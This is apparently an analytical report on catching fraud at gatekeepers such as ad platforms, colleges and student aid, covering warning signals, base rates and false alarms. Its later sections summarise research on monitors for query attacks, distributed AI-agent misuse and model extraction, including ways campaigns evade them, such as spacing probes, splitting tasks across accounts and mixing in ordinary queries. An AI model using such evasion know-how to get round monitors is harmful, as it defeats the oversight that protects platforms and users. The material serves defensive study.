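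These findings show that Meta missed ads it could have caught, but not why. One possible explanation is that the staff who receive journalists' reports do not pass them to the people who run ad review. Meta also removes far more of these ads than outsiders find. Meta says it took down more than 344,000 between November 2025 and January 2026, while Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports more than 25,000 for all of 2025. These figures don't show what share of the ads gets through, because Indicator counts only the ads it discovers.

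The role of Meta's official partners is harder to explain as an oversight. In December 2025, Reuters reported that one of Horwitz's test accounts had come from GatherOne, a major Meta partner in China. Seven months later, *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (Purnell, 2026) described a Tech Transparency Project report linking GatherOne to about 7,600 nudify ads in the preceding months. Meta gave ads from its top Chinese agencies special protection. When its software flagged one, the ad stayed up until a person checked it, which could take days or never happen.

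### When to ban an advertiser

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, according to Reuters. If those estimates are accurate, 19 of every 20 advertisers at the threshold are fraudulent and one is honest. The rule makes sense if wrongly banning one honest business does as much harm as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. A mistaken ban could badly hurt a small shop that depends on Facebook for customers, but 19 fraudsters can harm many people.

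A platform has options short of a ban, such as holding an ad until the advertiser proves who they are. Meta chose to charge suspected fraudsters more in its ad auctions. The company says tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue, which suggests the penalty discouraged some fraudsters. But Meta also earned more from each scam ad that still ran, and the people who saw those ads had no protection.

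The treatment of large customers is harder to defend. Reuters found that Meta would flag a small advertiser for financial fraud at least eight times before blocking it, while some large ones could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Advertisers that run more ads attract more mistaken flags, so a higher limit for them is reasonable. But Meta could account for this by using the share of an advertiser's ads that break the rules, without giving big spenders hundreds of extra chances.

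### Verifying advertisers

Checking advertisers' identities makes accounts harder to replace. Taiwan required it for all advertisers and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reports a 96% fall in investment scam ads, but it had also introduced AI scanning and a reporting portal. Some of the harm moved to other countries, because when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, Meta's software showed the same ads more often elsewhere.

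Meta's staff concluded that verification would have to be worldwide to avoid this. They estimated that the company could introduce it in any country in less than six weeks, at a total cost of about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue from advertisers it would have to block. Meta decided to wait until governments required it. But in March 2026, Meta said it would expand verification so that verified advertisers bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. It said the rest would come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop.

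A target based on revenue could still leave many disposable accounts unverified. A thousand new accounts that each spend $300 bring in only $300,000, which is negligible next to Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. A new scam account with a small budget can also look much like the ice cream shop. In 2022, Meta found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or low-quality products. An identity check would therefore be most useful before an account runs its first ad, when it has brought in no revenue.

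## Early signals and their false alarms

Before an account runs its first ad, a platform knows little about its owner. A month later it knows far more, but users may already have lost money. Early signals give institutions a chance to act before the harm, but they are unreliable because institutions have just as little information about honest newcomers.

Colleges need to find ghost students before paying out aid. Southwestern College in California pays it in the third week of the semester, according to The Hechinger Report's *As bot students continue to flood in, community colleges struggle to respond*. A ghost student whom staff find after that has taken aid money as well as a seat.

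Two documents give unusually detailed lists of signals. The State University of New York (SUNY) wrote *Application, Enrollment, Financial Aid, and Service/Digital Resource Fraud* (2025) as guidance for its campuses. *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity* (Gurley and Allen, 2026) reports interviews with seven people who used to work on advertising safety at online platforms. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, commissioned the interviews. Both documents collect practitioners' experience, but neither measures how many honest people show the same signals, so each institution has to estimate its own false-alarm rate.

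### The working list

The table lists the signals in the order they appear. "Recorded" means a public case or a practitioner's account supports the signal. "Inferred" means the signal follows from theory or general security practice.

| When | Signal | Basis | Who holds the data | Innocent explanation | Effort to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before submission | Public templates and forum talk about the gatekeeper | Recorded for manuscripts and advertising, inferred elsewhere | Anyone, if the forum is open | Applicants sharing advice | Low: move to a private group |
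| At submission | Text that software extracts but the page does not show | Recorded | The institution, if it keeps the original file | Template leftovers, searchable scans | Low: leave it out |
| At submission | Near-duplicates | Recorded | The institution or a shared portal | A common template, adviser or AI tool | Low: reword each copy |
| At submission | Bursts at odd hours | Recorded | The institution or a shared portal | Deadlines, group application sessions | Low: spread them out |
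| At submission | Shared devices, contact details or payment cards | Recorded | The institution, portal or payment company | Families, shelters, libraries | Medium: obtain separate ones |
| After a decision | Resubmission with small edits | Recorded in advertising, inferred elsewhere | The institution, if it keeps rejected versions | Genuine revision | Low to medium: change more each time |
| After a decision | Scores bunched just above a cutoff | Inferred | The institution only | A published cutoff, rounding | Medium: aim higher |
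| After a decision | Appeals that ask about criteria | Inferred | Appeals staff | Wanting to understand a rejection | Low: don't ask |
| Across stages | A person or record that no longer matches itself | Recorded | Several offices, each with a part | Marriage, moving house, typing errors | High: keep one identity consistent |

### Before and at submission

The earliest warnings come from places where people discuss the gatekeeper. Gurley and Allen's interviewees recommend watching the sites where fraudsters share tactics and sell services. They add that getting into these groups and understanding the discussion takes expertise, and that some outside vendors specialise in this work.

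A social media post apparently inspired the hidden prompts found in research papers, and a journal that noticed it could have started scanning manuscripts eight months before the news broke. But most forum posts give honest advice, and few identify a particular submission. An institution is better off using a post to fix the weakness it reveals, or to search for copies of its template, than trying to identify who wrote it.

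Hidden text, which software extracts but a reader can't see, is the most specific sign in the list once a file arrives. The institution has to look for it in the file, because an AI that ignores hidden text rarely reports it. Some hidden text is harmless. Software that makes a scanned document searchable adds an invisible layer of text over the picture of the page, which screen readers can also use. That layer should repeat the words in the picture, so a detector that compares the two can clear the file, while one that only looks for invisible characters would flag it.

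Near-duplicates can reveal that one group wrote many applications. SUNY tells its campuses to look for applications with identical self-reported grades, no listed activities and no test scores. Another sign is a run of email addresses that all consist of a full name followed by a few numbers or letters. Millions of honest people have such an address, so the pattern is a useful signal only when it recurs across a batch. A chatbot can easily word every application differently, so shared blanks may remain a useful signal for longer than shared wording. Fraudsters are less likely to think of varying what they leave blank.

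Bursts of applications are easy to spot, but a fraud ring can easily avoid them by spreading its applications over a week. SUNY describes batches of 10 to 100 applications that arrive together and receive consecutive ID numbers. Prince George's Community College in Maryland received 80 fake applications in one day, about one every seven minutes. A school counsellor helping a class of 30 students apply in one afternoon would produce a similar pattern, but a phone call to the school could distinguish the two. An alarm based on volume also misses small, fast operations. One of Gurley and Allen's interviewees said that illegal sellers want "1000 highly targeted views in 10 minutes" and then disappear.

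Shared details are harder to vary because each new device, phone number or payment card costs something. *Potential Fraud Involving FAFSA from Dependent Students with Unusual Parent Data* describes suspicious information about parents that the US Department of Education's inspector general found on several students' aid forms in March 2025. The department flagged the students for identity checks. Real siblings also list the same parents, so the repetition is more suspicious if, for example, the supposed siblings were born three months apart. SUNY has seen large numbers of applications from a single one-bedroom apartment, and others that gave a stadium or cinema as the home address, though a fraudster can replace such an address with a real home address in seconds.

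In advertising, interviewees had the most confidence in links to accounts the platform had already removed, such as a shared device, network address or payment details. Prepaid cards weaken the payment link because a fraudster can use each card once. Some platforms never receive this information. A company that runs its own advertising system has the advertiser's full history, but one that shows ads through an outside network may learn only a reseller's name.

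### After a decision

Gurley and Allen's interviewees said that fraudsters often return with the same or very similar content after a platform removes their accounts. The platform can recognise this content only if it kept the rejected version. Treating resubmission as a warning sign in grants and admissions is an inference, and a risky one, because a researcher who edits a rejected proposal is usually doing what the reviewers asked.

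The kind of edit someone makes between attempts is more informative than the number of attempts. Someone responding to criticism tends to change several things at once, where reviewers raised problems, while someone who is probing has a reason to change one thing at a time, to see which change affected the decision. An adversary can disguise this by adding irrelevant edits, but then learns less from each decision.

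Scores bunched just above a cutoff may mean that people have learned it. Suppose a gatekeeper scores submissions in whole points and passes those at 70 or above. In past years, about 100 submissions received each score from 67 to 72. This year, 60 submissions score 69 and 150 score 70. Chance alone would rarely move an expected count of 100 by more than about 20, so something has changed. If the cutoff is secret, ordinary applicants have no reason to stop just above it, so a leak is a serious possibility.

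The institution still can't tell which of the 150 people knew the cutoff. The excess is only about 50, so if the past pattern still holds, suspecting everyone at 70 would be wrong about at least two-thirds of them. The bunching may also have an innocent cause, since human graders sometimes raise borderline scores and an AI scorer may tend to give round numbers. Rescoring last year's submissions with this year's system would show whether the scorer causes it. The institution needs most of a cycle's scores to see the bunching, so this signal is more useful for repairing the gatekeeper than for judging anyone in that cycle.

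Questions about criteria in appeals are the weakest signal in the list. Almost anyone rejected without explanation would want to know why, and institutions should want them to ask. Such questions are informative only in bulk, for example if thirty unrelated accounts ask about the same threshold in the same words. Even then, they may have copied a template from an advice site. Counting such questions against people would punish them for using a right the institution had given them, and an adversary could avoid the signal by not appealing.

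### Records that stop matching

A person's details can be plausible at every stage and still conflict when compared. SUNY warns about repeated requests to change a name, date of birth or Social Security number, especially alongside a request for transcripts. Federal Student Aid's *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026), from the US office that runs federal student grants and loans, adds to these warning signs conflicting aid forms, unusual changes of address and a history of enrolling at several colleges without earning much credit.

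Platforms look for similar breaks in an account's behaviour. A musician's account that last bought ads years ago may suddenly start spending heavily on them, or its logins may jump between countries. The account's age is little help, because a stolen account can be many years old.

These signals are harder to avoid because the adversary has to keep one identity consistent for months. They are also harder to collect because different offices see different parts. In a college, admissions staff see the application, the registrar sees the courses and the cashier sees where the money goes. Delgado Community College in Louisiana requires its departments to tell the aid office immediately about fraudulent documents. At Nevada State University, the cashier's office searches for suspicious records before issuing refunds. Federal Student Aid warns that colleges are likely to miss signs of risk that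 develop later if they check only when they first award aid.

Some patterns are visible only in data from more than one college. TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026) reports that unusual patterns in federal aid data led to the ghost-student charges of October 2026 and the seizure of more than $750,000 in cryptocurrency.

Honest people's details also change when they marry, move house, transfer between colleges or correct typing errors. Gurley and Allen's interviewees gave similar examples from advertising, such as a family that shares a business account from several locations or a real company that adds a new credit card. Consistent details don't prove honesty either. SUNY reports that fraudsters have broken into school systems, stolen identities and then arranged for the real students' transcripts to go to another college, so every record in such an application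 would match.

### The same detector at two base rates

How much a flag means depends on the base rate as well as on the detector:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The false-positive rate is the share of honest submissions that the detector wrongly flags. The table applies a detector with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate to two pools of 10,000 submissions. The first pool's base rate is roughly that of hidden text in résumés, and the second's is roughly that of fraud in California's college applications in 2024.

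| | 1% manipulated | 31% manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated submissions | 100 | 3,100 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 2,790 |
| Honest submissions wrongly flagged | 198 | 138 |
| Precision | 31% | 95% |

An honest person has the same 2% chance of being wrongly flagged in both pools, but how confident the institution can be that a flagged person did something wrong depends on the pool.

Most detectors score each submission and flag those above a threshold. A higher threshold flags fewer honest people but misses more manipulation, so the college and the employer need different settings. To match the college's 95% precision without losing recall, the employer would have to cut its false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.05%, or roughly one honest applicant in 2,100. In practice, a threshold that strict would also lower recall. If recall fell to 50%, a college using the employer's threshold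 would miss 1,550 fraudulent applications instead of 310, and would spare only about 135 honest applicants a flag.

The employer could instead wait for a second signal. Suppose the second one appears in half of manipulated submissions and 5% of honest ones. If the two signals are independent, 45 manipulated and about 10 honest submissions would show both, for a precision of 82%. However, 55 of the 100 manipulated submissions would escape, and many signals are not independent. Gurley and Allen's interviewees insisted that "one signal is never enough", but a second signal adds very little if it has the same innocent cause as the first. For example, a family that shares an address probably shares a computer too.

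Base rates differ even within one state system. In July 2025, Fortune reported that the LightLeap software had flagged 7.6% of applications in the Santa Barbara district and 65.3% in the much smaller Lassen district. These figures include false alarms. If the software had the error rates in the example, which nobody has established, about a quarter of Santa Barbara's flags would have been wrong, compared with about 1% of Lassen's.

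The base rate can also change within weeks. Merced College removed about half of its first 15,000 registrations for spring 2025 as fraudulent, then about 20% of the next 7,500, according to Fortune (2025). A threshold set during an attack will be too aggressive after the attack subsides, so staff need to re-estimate the base rate for each group of applicants.

### How signals wear out

When an institution acts on a signal, it gives adversaries a reason to stop producing it. If a college rejects a hundred applications with the same area code, the next batch will probably have different ones. Publishing the signal speeds this up. SUNY's guidance lists such signals on a public website, so a fraudster can learn from it not to use a stadium as a home address. Publication still helps because small colleges without security staff can use the list, and many fraudsters will never read it. SUNY updated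 the list two months after issuing it.

Signals can also become less useful even when nobody has acted on them. A sudden change of language used to suggest that someone had taken over an advertiser's account. Interviewees told Gurley and Allen that such changes are now less common because fraudsters can use AI to translate. California Community Colleges' *Fraud FAQ* says bots were "originally very easy to detect" but are rapidly becoming more sophisticated.

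A falling number of alerts may mean less fraud or worse detection, and losses help to distinguish the two. Suppose a college catches 1,000 ghost students in one term and later learns that it paid 20 others. The next term it catches 400 and again pays 20. If only the amount of fraud had changed, the college would have paid about eight. Instead, the share who escaped detection rose from 2.0% to 4.8%.

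This comparison works only if staff have had equal time to discover fraud in both terms. Some fraud is found late, so the latest term nearly always looks better than it was. To correct for this, staff can count each case under the term in which the student enrolled, and include only cases found within a set period, such as six months, after that term began.

Late discoveries are a second warning. At the College of Southern Nevada, an audit found $7.4 million in unpaid tuition and fees from ghost students, according to SUNY. If victims, teachers or auditors discover a growing share of cases, the college's own alerts are probably missing the current method of fraud.

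Both warnings depend on someone eventually discovering the fraud, so staff should also inspect submissions that raised no alarm. Gurley and Allen report that large platforms regularly review random samples of the ads users see to estimate what share breaks the rules. A college could do the same by verifying the identities of 300 randomly chosen applicants whom its software had cleared. If all 300 were genuine, the share of fakes among all cleared applicants would very likely be below 1%.

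The institution also has to keep its definition of fraud constant. Interviewees described how a platform might ban ads for "ad farms", websites that exist only to show advertising, and privately define them as pages where ads fill 30% of the space. If it raised that figure to 80%, the number of violations would fall even though users saw the same ads. The interviewees want to keep such definitions secret from the public, because fraudsters would exploit them, but they suggest giving auditors and regulators the full history so they can check whether an apparent improvement is real.

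A signal that has weakened can still be worth keeping if it is easy to check. Fraudsters who have learned to avoid shared phone numbers still have to pay for separate ones, and they may go back to sharing numbers if the college stops checking.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

False alarms affect some groups more than others. A detector with an overall false-positive rate of 2% could wrongly flag 11% of a group that makes up a tenth of honest applicants, and 1% of the rest. An institution that measured only the overall rate would miss this difference. The group is also likely to trigger the same alarm every time, because a shared address or writing style doesn't change between applications.

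Shared households are the clearest example, because siblings have the same parents and address, and often the same computer. People in shelters and prisons share an address with many strangers. SUNY lists the use of prisoners' identities as a red flag, which makes sense because a prisoner may not notice the theft. But some prisoners are real students, and federal rules let colleges adapt the identity check for them.

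Teachers' impressions can work against people who write in a second language. The Los Angeles Times article *Fake students enrolled in community colleges. One bot-sleuthing professor fights back* (2021) describes how professors at Californian colleges reported suspected bots that year because of their odd written answers, but a student who relies on a translation app might also write oddly. According to the same article, professors at Los Angeles Pierce College were advised to drop inactive students who had not been in touch within 24 hours. That deadline could exclude a real student with a night shift or a broken laptop, yet miss a bot that sends a message in time.

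SUNY reports that after Pierce removed known ghost students, its enrolment fell 36%, from 7,658 to 4,937. When fakes are that common, even a crude rule will remove mostly fakes, which makes it easy to overlook the real students it also removes.

In advertising, small businesses are more exposed than large ones to false suspicion of fraud. Gurley and Allen describe firms that come under suspicion because one of their account managers has a history of fraud. One such manager barely affects the record of a large company with many account managers, but can make a shop with only one or two look fraudulent. A new shop that spends heavily on advertising in its first week also looks much like a scammer, and interviewees said this is one reason platforms hesitate to act against new accounts.

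People who use common templates or assistive software can trigger the checks for near-duplicates and hidden text. They may not know what their file contains, so a message accusing them of manipulation would be unfair and give them nothing useful to correct.

### Checks in place of rejections

A wrongful flag does little harm if it leads to a quick identity check, but it can cost someone a job or a college place if it leads to a rejection. US student aid has followed this reasoning since 26 April 2026. Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a system that screens every application for federal aid and sorts applicants into four groups instead of using one threshold:

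| Risk | What happens |
|---|---|
| Low | The form goes through normally |
| Moderate | The form goes through, and colleges receive a note suggesting that they may want to check |
| High | The applicant has to show identification and take a live photo |
| Highest | The system rejects the form, and the applicant has to contact a college |

The Department of Education also screened forms submitted before the system started and selected about 300,000 for verification. It expects only a "small number" of rejected applications to need a further check by a college. According to NASFAA's *Education Department Launches New FAFSA Fraud Prevention Tool*, the president of the national association of aid administrators pressed the department to say how many. Even if only 5% of the 300,000 forms belonged to real students, 15,000 students would have had to prove who they were.

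A college can't refuse aid to a student just because they were flagged. Federal Student Aid's *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* (2026) states that if an admitted or enrolled student asks for help, the college must offer an identity check in person or by video, and must continue processing the aid if the student passes. The college has no such duty to applicants it hasn't admitted, so it could reject a flagged applicant without ever offering the check. The California State Auditor has included this risk in its audit, which covers whether colleges' fraud tools could deny admission to legitimate students and how those students can prove their identity.

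A college that pays aid to a fake student has to return the money, even if it had no warning. The guidance mentions no comparable cost for delaying a real student, so a college that looked only at its own budget would flag too many people.

A check can itself exclude people. The online version of the federal check works only on a phone or tablet, although applicants may borrow one. Biometric Update's *New identity checks reshaping US federal student aid* says that too many mistaken flags burden aid offices and can delay students' money. Colleges can reduce this burden by matching the check to the level of risk. According to EDUCAUSE's *How One College System Tackled Enrollment Fraud* (2026), about two dozen colleges in Alabama do this, so most real students face fewer steps. That description comes from a conference session the colleges presented with their software supplier, and it includes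 no error rates.

The check also has to suit the signal. An identity document can settle a question about a shared address, but not whether someone hid text in a résumé. If hidden text is suspected, the employer can remove it and score the résumé again, then have a person read what was hidden. An essay suspiciously similar to others calls for a conversation with the applicant about its content. Bunched scores call for an investigation of the gatekeeper, because they don't identify any individual.

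Checking flagged applicants may cost less than expected. One of Gurley and Allen's interviewees estimated that an identity check costs a platform about a dollar. At that price, checking all 288 people whom the example detector flagged at the 1% base rate would cost less than $300, while rejecting them would turn away 198 honest applicants. Staff time is often the larger expense, but platforms and colleges also have cheaper options. A platform can limit an account's posts or freeze its payments while it investigates. A college can hold back a refund until a teacher confirms that the student has attended, which catches some ghost students after enrolment but before they receive any money.

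Where fraud is most common, staff can't check everyone. Lassen's software flagged 4,652 of 7,129 applications. The federal system rejects the riskiest forms and leaves the student to make contact. This saves a lot of work, because most fraudsters won't turn up for an identity check. But some real students may not understand the message, or may lack the time or confidence to respond.

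## Linking attempts across accounts

An adversary needs seven tries to find a hidden cutoff to within 1% by halving the range each time, and those tries can come from different accounts. If seven accounts make one try each and the same person sees all the results, a monitor that counts attempts per account records only one for each, and a limit of three never takes effect. Ghost-student rings already work roughly this way, since each fake student may apply only once.

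Defenders can still detect a probing campaign from its submissions, because probers tend to change one thing at a time. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that this produces a conspicuous run of nearly identical queries in quick succession. To find such a run when it is spread across many accounts, a defender has to compare each submission with earlier ones from all accounts.

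### Detectors with memory

A detector with memory converts each submission into a fingerprint, a short code or list of numbers that changes only a little when the submission does. It stores the fingerprint, compares it with earlier ones, and raises an alarm if it finds a close match or a chain of them. An ordinary checksum would not work, because changing a single character produces a completely different code. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes how Blacklight, a 2022 detector, avoids this problem by fingerprinting many small pieces of an image separately, so that most pieces still match after a small edit.

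Researchers developed these detectors to protect image classifiers. An attacker alters a picture slightly, checks how the model labels it, and repeats this until the model makes the mistake the attacker wants. Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published the first such detector in 2020. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the detector compared each image with the last 50 from the same user, so an attacker could defeat it by opening more accounts. Blacklight fixed this by keeping one database of image fingerprints for all users.

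Eykholt and colleagues ran 100 attacks on a small image model. Without a monitor, all 100 succeeded, after about 72 queries on average. With Blacklight running, 87 failed, and it detected them after about 22 queries on average. But Blacklight stored fingerprints of only the last 50 queries, so an attacker could evade it by spacing out the probes. A platform that receives millions of posts a day has to limit how many fingerprints it stores, but a college or funder can keep them for years.

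Comparing submissions across all accounts creates more opportunities for false matches. Eykholt and colleagues found no false matches among about 132,000 photographs and voice commands, but two strangers' photographs are rarely as similar as two cover letters written from the same template. Wang and colleagues cite other research which found that existing detectors flagged many honest users when their thresholds were set to catch most attacks.

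*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that examines the whole chain of queries instead of a single match. It links each new query to the most similar earlier ones. An attack produces a tree, with a cluster of small variations around one image, then a step to a better version with its own cluster. Honest queries are mostly unconnected or form random clumps. The detector wrongly flagged 0.04% of honest images. When attackers adapted to the defence, 4% of their attacks succeeded, compared with 78% against Blacklight.

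A defender can answer a matching query instead of rejecting it. Wang and colleagues suggest returning the stored answer to the earlier query, so the attacker learns nothing new. A gatekeeper could do the same with a resubmission that differs by a few words, but it would need another way to handle small edits that matter, such as a corrected grade.

### Honest look-alikes

Security-camera footage contains thousands of nearly identical frames, so a detector that relies on similarity alone may mistake them for an attack. When Lee and colleagues find a run of similar queries, they therefore also test whether the model's scores for those queries are connected over time. The scores should be connected in an attack, because the attacker uses each answer to choose the next query, but not in ordinary footage. In their tests, the two checks together caught every attack sequence and wrongly flagged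 at most 6% of benign ones. A leading earlier method caught 97% of attacks but wrongly flagged 42% of benign sequences.

This kind of check might distinguish thirty classmates who used one template from one person behind thirty accounts. A prober's scores should move toward the cutoff over successive attempts, while the classmates' scores should not depend on the order in which they applied. The check would not distinguish a prober from a researcher who revises a rejected proposal, because both change their submissions in response to the last result. It is therefore most useful when the versions come from people who claim to be unrelated, since an honest researcher has no reason to send a revision under a stranger's name.

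### Campaigns without near-copies

Some campaigns give each account a different task. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies cyberattacks in which each account asks an AI agent for one harmless-looking piece of a larger job. The paper's monitor gives every request a suspicion score, groups requests with similar content regardless of who sent them, and adds up the highest scores in each group. When the total is high enough, an LLM reads the most suspicious requests together. About 99% of traffic passes with almost no extra delay.

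The improvement was useful but modest. With ten honest conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns and refused 2.4% to 3.1% of honest conversations. A standard monitor, which read one conversation at a time, caught 75% and refused a similar share of honest ones. With a hundred honest conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, and each refused 1.5% of honest conversations. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 honest conversations, that rate would mean refusing about 400 honest ones.

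The researchers also spent two months trying to defeat their own monitor. It turned out to catch people who were simply trying to talk the model out of its rules, because they reused versions of the same request across accounts. An early version gave too many false alarms because it kept ambiguous requests in memory too long. An institution that stores suspicions as well as fingerprints therefore needs a rule for when those records expire.

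*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) presents a detector that works without identifying accounts. Model extraction means copying a model by training another model on its answers. The detector tests whether the combined content of 1,500 queries differs from past honest traffic. It gave false alarms for 0.3% of honest batches. It caught 59% of batches in which an attacker had sent 5% of the queries, 94% when the share was 10%, and all of them at 25%. An alarm shows that the traffic has changed but doesn't identify who caused the change.

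On a site with ratings, a defender can start from the damage and work back to the accounts. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, first measure how far an item's ratings in each period depart from their usual pattern, and subtract the departure that chance alone would produce. Only then do they look at who gave the ratings:

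account score = sum over all periods of (ratings the account gave × excess distortion in that period)

An account builds up a high score by repeatedly appearing where ratings are distorted. Activity alone does not raise the score on average, because positive and negative values cancel out. The researchers tested this by adding simulated manipulators to real Amazon reviews. As they concentrated the same fake reviews in fewer accounts, the chance that a manipulator scored higher than an honest account rose from 50%, the level expected by chance, to 80%.

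An admissions office could follow the same order, first looking for too many scores just above its cutoff and then checking whether one adviser, school or device recurs among the affected applications. Guo and colleagues stress that neither the distortion nor the recurrence proves coordination. Their method also misses identities that a ring uses only once.

### Fifty colluding accounts in real traffic

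*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines what a defender can learn when colluding accounts copy an AI model but share no device, network address or payment card. In 2026 Anthropic reported copying that ran through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total.

Khilar used WildChat, a public log of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each network address as an account. Khilar then added 50 colluding accounts to a week of traffic. Each sent about as many questions as a typical user, roughly 33 a week, so none stood out on its own. The detectors summarised the topics each account asked about, compared them with the previous four weeks, and looked for a group of accounts that differed from normal in the same way. They raised an alarm if that group was more unusual than the groups found in almost all past weeks.

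After developing the method on one set of weeks, Khilar ran it once, unchanged, on 17 later weeks. Simple campaigns, which sent questions from a single mathematics dataset, set off the three main detectors in 86% to 100% of those weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Monitors that checked one account at a time had caught essentially none in the earlier weeks. When campaigns mixed in ordinary questions, two of the three detectors failed completely. The third uses only the direction in which each account differs from normal, not how far, and still caught 50% to 96% of these mixed campaigns. The table shows its results in the later weeks.

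| What Khilar added to the traffic | Weeks with an alarm |
|---|---|
| A simple campaign | 100% |
| A campaign disguised with ordinary questions | 50–96% |
| A campaign designed to be as hard to detect as possible | 4% or less |
| An honest team testing the model from ten accounts | 100% |
| An honest team testing the model from three accounts | 34% |
| Nothing | 2% or less |

The honest team of ten set off the alarm every time because a customer who tests a model on a standard set of maths questions looks like someone copying it. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing. It also identifies only part of a campaign. In the earlier weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts one detector flagged were colluders, but they were only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. Campaigns that adapted to the detectors were detected much less often, in some cases almost never.

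In most of these tests, colluders made up at least 14% of accounts, far more than a large service would expect. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. The detector had picked the wrong group. When Khilar scored the true colluders as a group, they exceeded the alarm threshold at every size tested, up to 10,000 accounts.

A partial list of colluders from another source makes the rest much easier to find. Given 30% of the colluders, a search for the accounts most similar to them raised the total found to 96–100% of the campaign. The test was idealised, because Khilar set the thresholds with information a real defender would not have, and the search used the campaign's true size. The search also added the 50 most similar accounts when only 35 colluders were missing, so at least 15 of the added accounts were honest.

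### The most distinctive honest group

Khilar attributes most of these results to benign coordination, in which honest users look alike because they share a deadline, template, adviser or tool. To avoid constant false alarms, a defender has to set the alarm threshold high enough that even the most distinctive honest group scores below it in almost every week. The defender can then detect a campaign only if it stands out more than that group.

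If an honest group sometimes behaves exactly like the campaign, any detector will flag the two equally often, so limiting false alarms also limits how often it can catch the campaign. Suppose such a group appears in a share π of weeks, and the defender accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks. Then no test can catch the campaign in more than α/π of weeks. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limit is 10% if the honest group appears every tenth week and 2% if it appears every other week.

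A campaign that differs even slightly from honest groups is easier to catch because evidence accumulates. Catching it takes roughly ln(1/α)/D weeks, where D is the average evidence per week. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, that is about nine weeks, and a disguise that halves D doubles it to about eighteen. A platform may be able to wait that long, but either delay is too long for a college that pays out aid in the third week of the semester.

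The limit depends only on honest behaviour, so an institution can measure it before any attack. It also changes over time. One measure of coordination among Khilar's honest users was about twice as high in later weeks as in earlier ones. Thresholds set once on early data triggered false alarms in 12% of later honest weeks instead of the intended 1%.

The method from Liu and colleagues gave 0.3% false alarms in their own tests but 11.6% in Khilar's, probably because honest behaviour had no chance to change in the first tests. Liu and colleagues took the honest queries for setting the threshold and for testing it from the same collections.

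The idea of a limit set by honest groups also applies to applications, but Khilar's detection rates don't. A chat user may send dozens of questions a week, while an applicant often submits one file, which gives a detector much less to compare. But institutions often have the contact and payment details that Khilar assumed would not help.

In Khilar's experiments, campaigns that evaded every detector gained at most 42% as much as an easily detected one, partly because the questions they sent as camouflage didn't help train the copied model. That reassuring result doesn't carry over to student aid fraud either, because a ghost student doesn't collect any less aid by making the application look ordinary.

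### A deadline week at a college

Suppose a college receives 4,000 applications in the week of its deadline. It scores groups of applications by how much more alike they are than a random group of the same size, which would score 1. Applications from 60 students at one high school, who used their counsellor's essay template, score 5. Those from 40 clients of a private adviser score 6, and 35 from a fraud ring score 4.

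If the college flagged the ring by this score, it would also have to flag the 60 students and the 40 clients. Only 35 of the 135 flagged applicants, or 26%, would be fraudulent. In a quiet week in February, when no honest group scores above 2, the same ring would stand out. The college should therefore compare a deadline week with earlier deadline weeks rather than with an average week.

Staff can also make the ring easier to spot by identifying the honest groups. If applicants name their school and adviser, and both confirm which applicants are theirs, staff can set those 100 applications aside, leaving the ring as the most distinctive group. Confirmation is necessary because a fraudster could name the same adviser.

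A more lasting solution is to look for behavior that separates rings from honest groups. Classmates may share a template, but they usually have their own bank accounts, while a ring has to collect its money somewhere. Suppose 11 of the 35 fake students later ask the college to pay their aid into the same account. Staff could then search for other applications that resemble those 11, which make up 31% of the ring, about the share Khilar's search started from. The college would probably not have found the ring from the text alone, because it makes up less than 1% of all applications. Staff would still need to check each result, since some of the adviser's clients might also resemble the ring.

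### Why small institutions need pooled data

A small institution may receive too little of a campaign to see any pattern. Suppose a ring sends 60 applications to 30 colleges, two to each. The 60 applications form 1,770 pairs, but only 30 of those pairs went to the same college. Colleges working separately can therefore compare fewer than 2% of the pairs. Khilar found the same weakness when splitting accounts into small groups with one colluder in each. Every detector failed in all 352 tests.

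Small institutions also have few past records to compare against. If a defender sets a threshold by ranking the current period against n past honest ones, the lowest false-alarm rate it can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). A college with records of ten past deadlines can't guarantee a rate below about 9%, and would need 99 to reach 1%. A hundred colleges pooling their records could collect that many in one year, but the comparison would work only if their applicants behaved similarly.

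California's colleges already pool some data through a shared portal and common software. But pooling also introduces innocent duplicates that can look like coordinated applications. An honest student may send the same essay to ten colleges, and a job seeker may send the same résumé to fifty employers. A pooled detector has to recognise that these copies belong to one person before it looks for coordinated groups.

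Pooling can also dilute a ring that targets only a few institutions. Thirty-five fake applications are 3.5% of the 1,000 that one college receives, but only 0.035% of a national pool of 100,000. Institutions could avoid much of this problem by first matching details that cost money to replace, such as bank accounts, and then comparing text only among applications linked to those matches.

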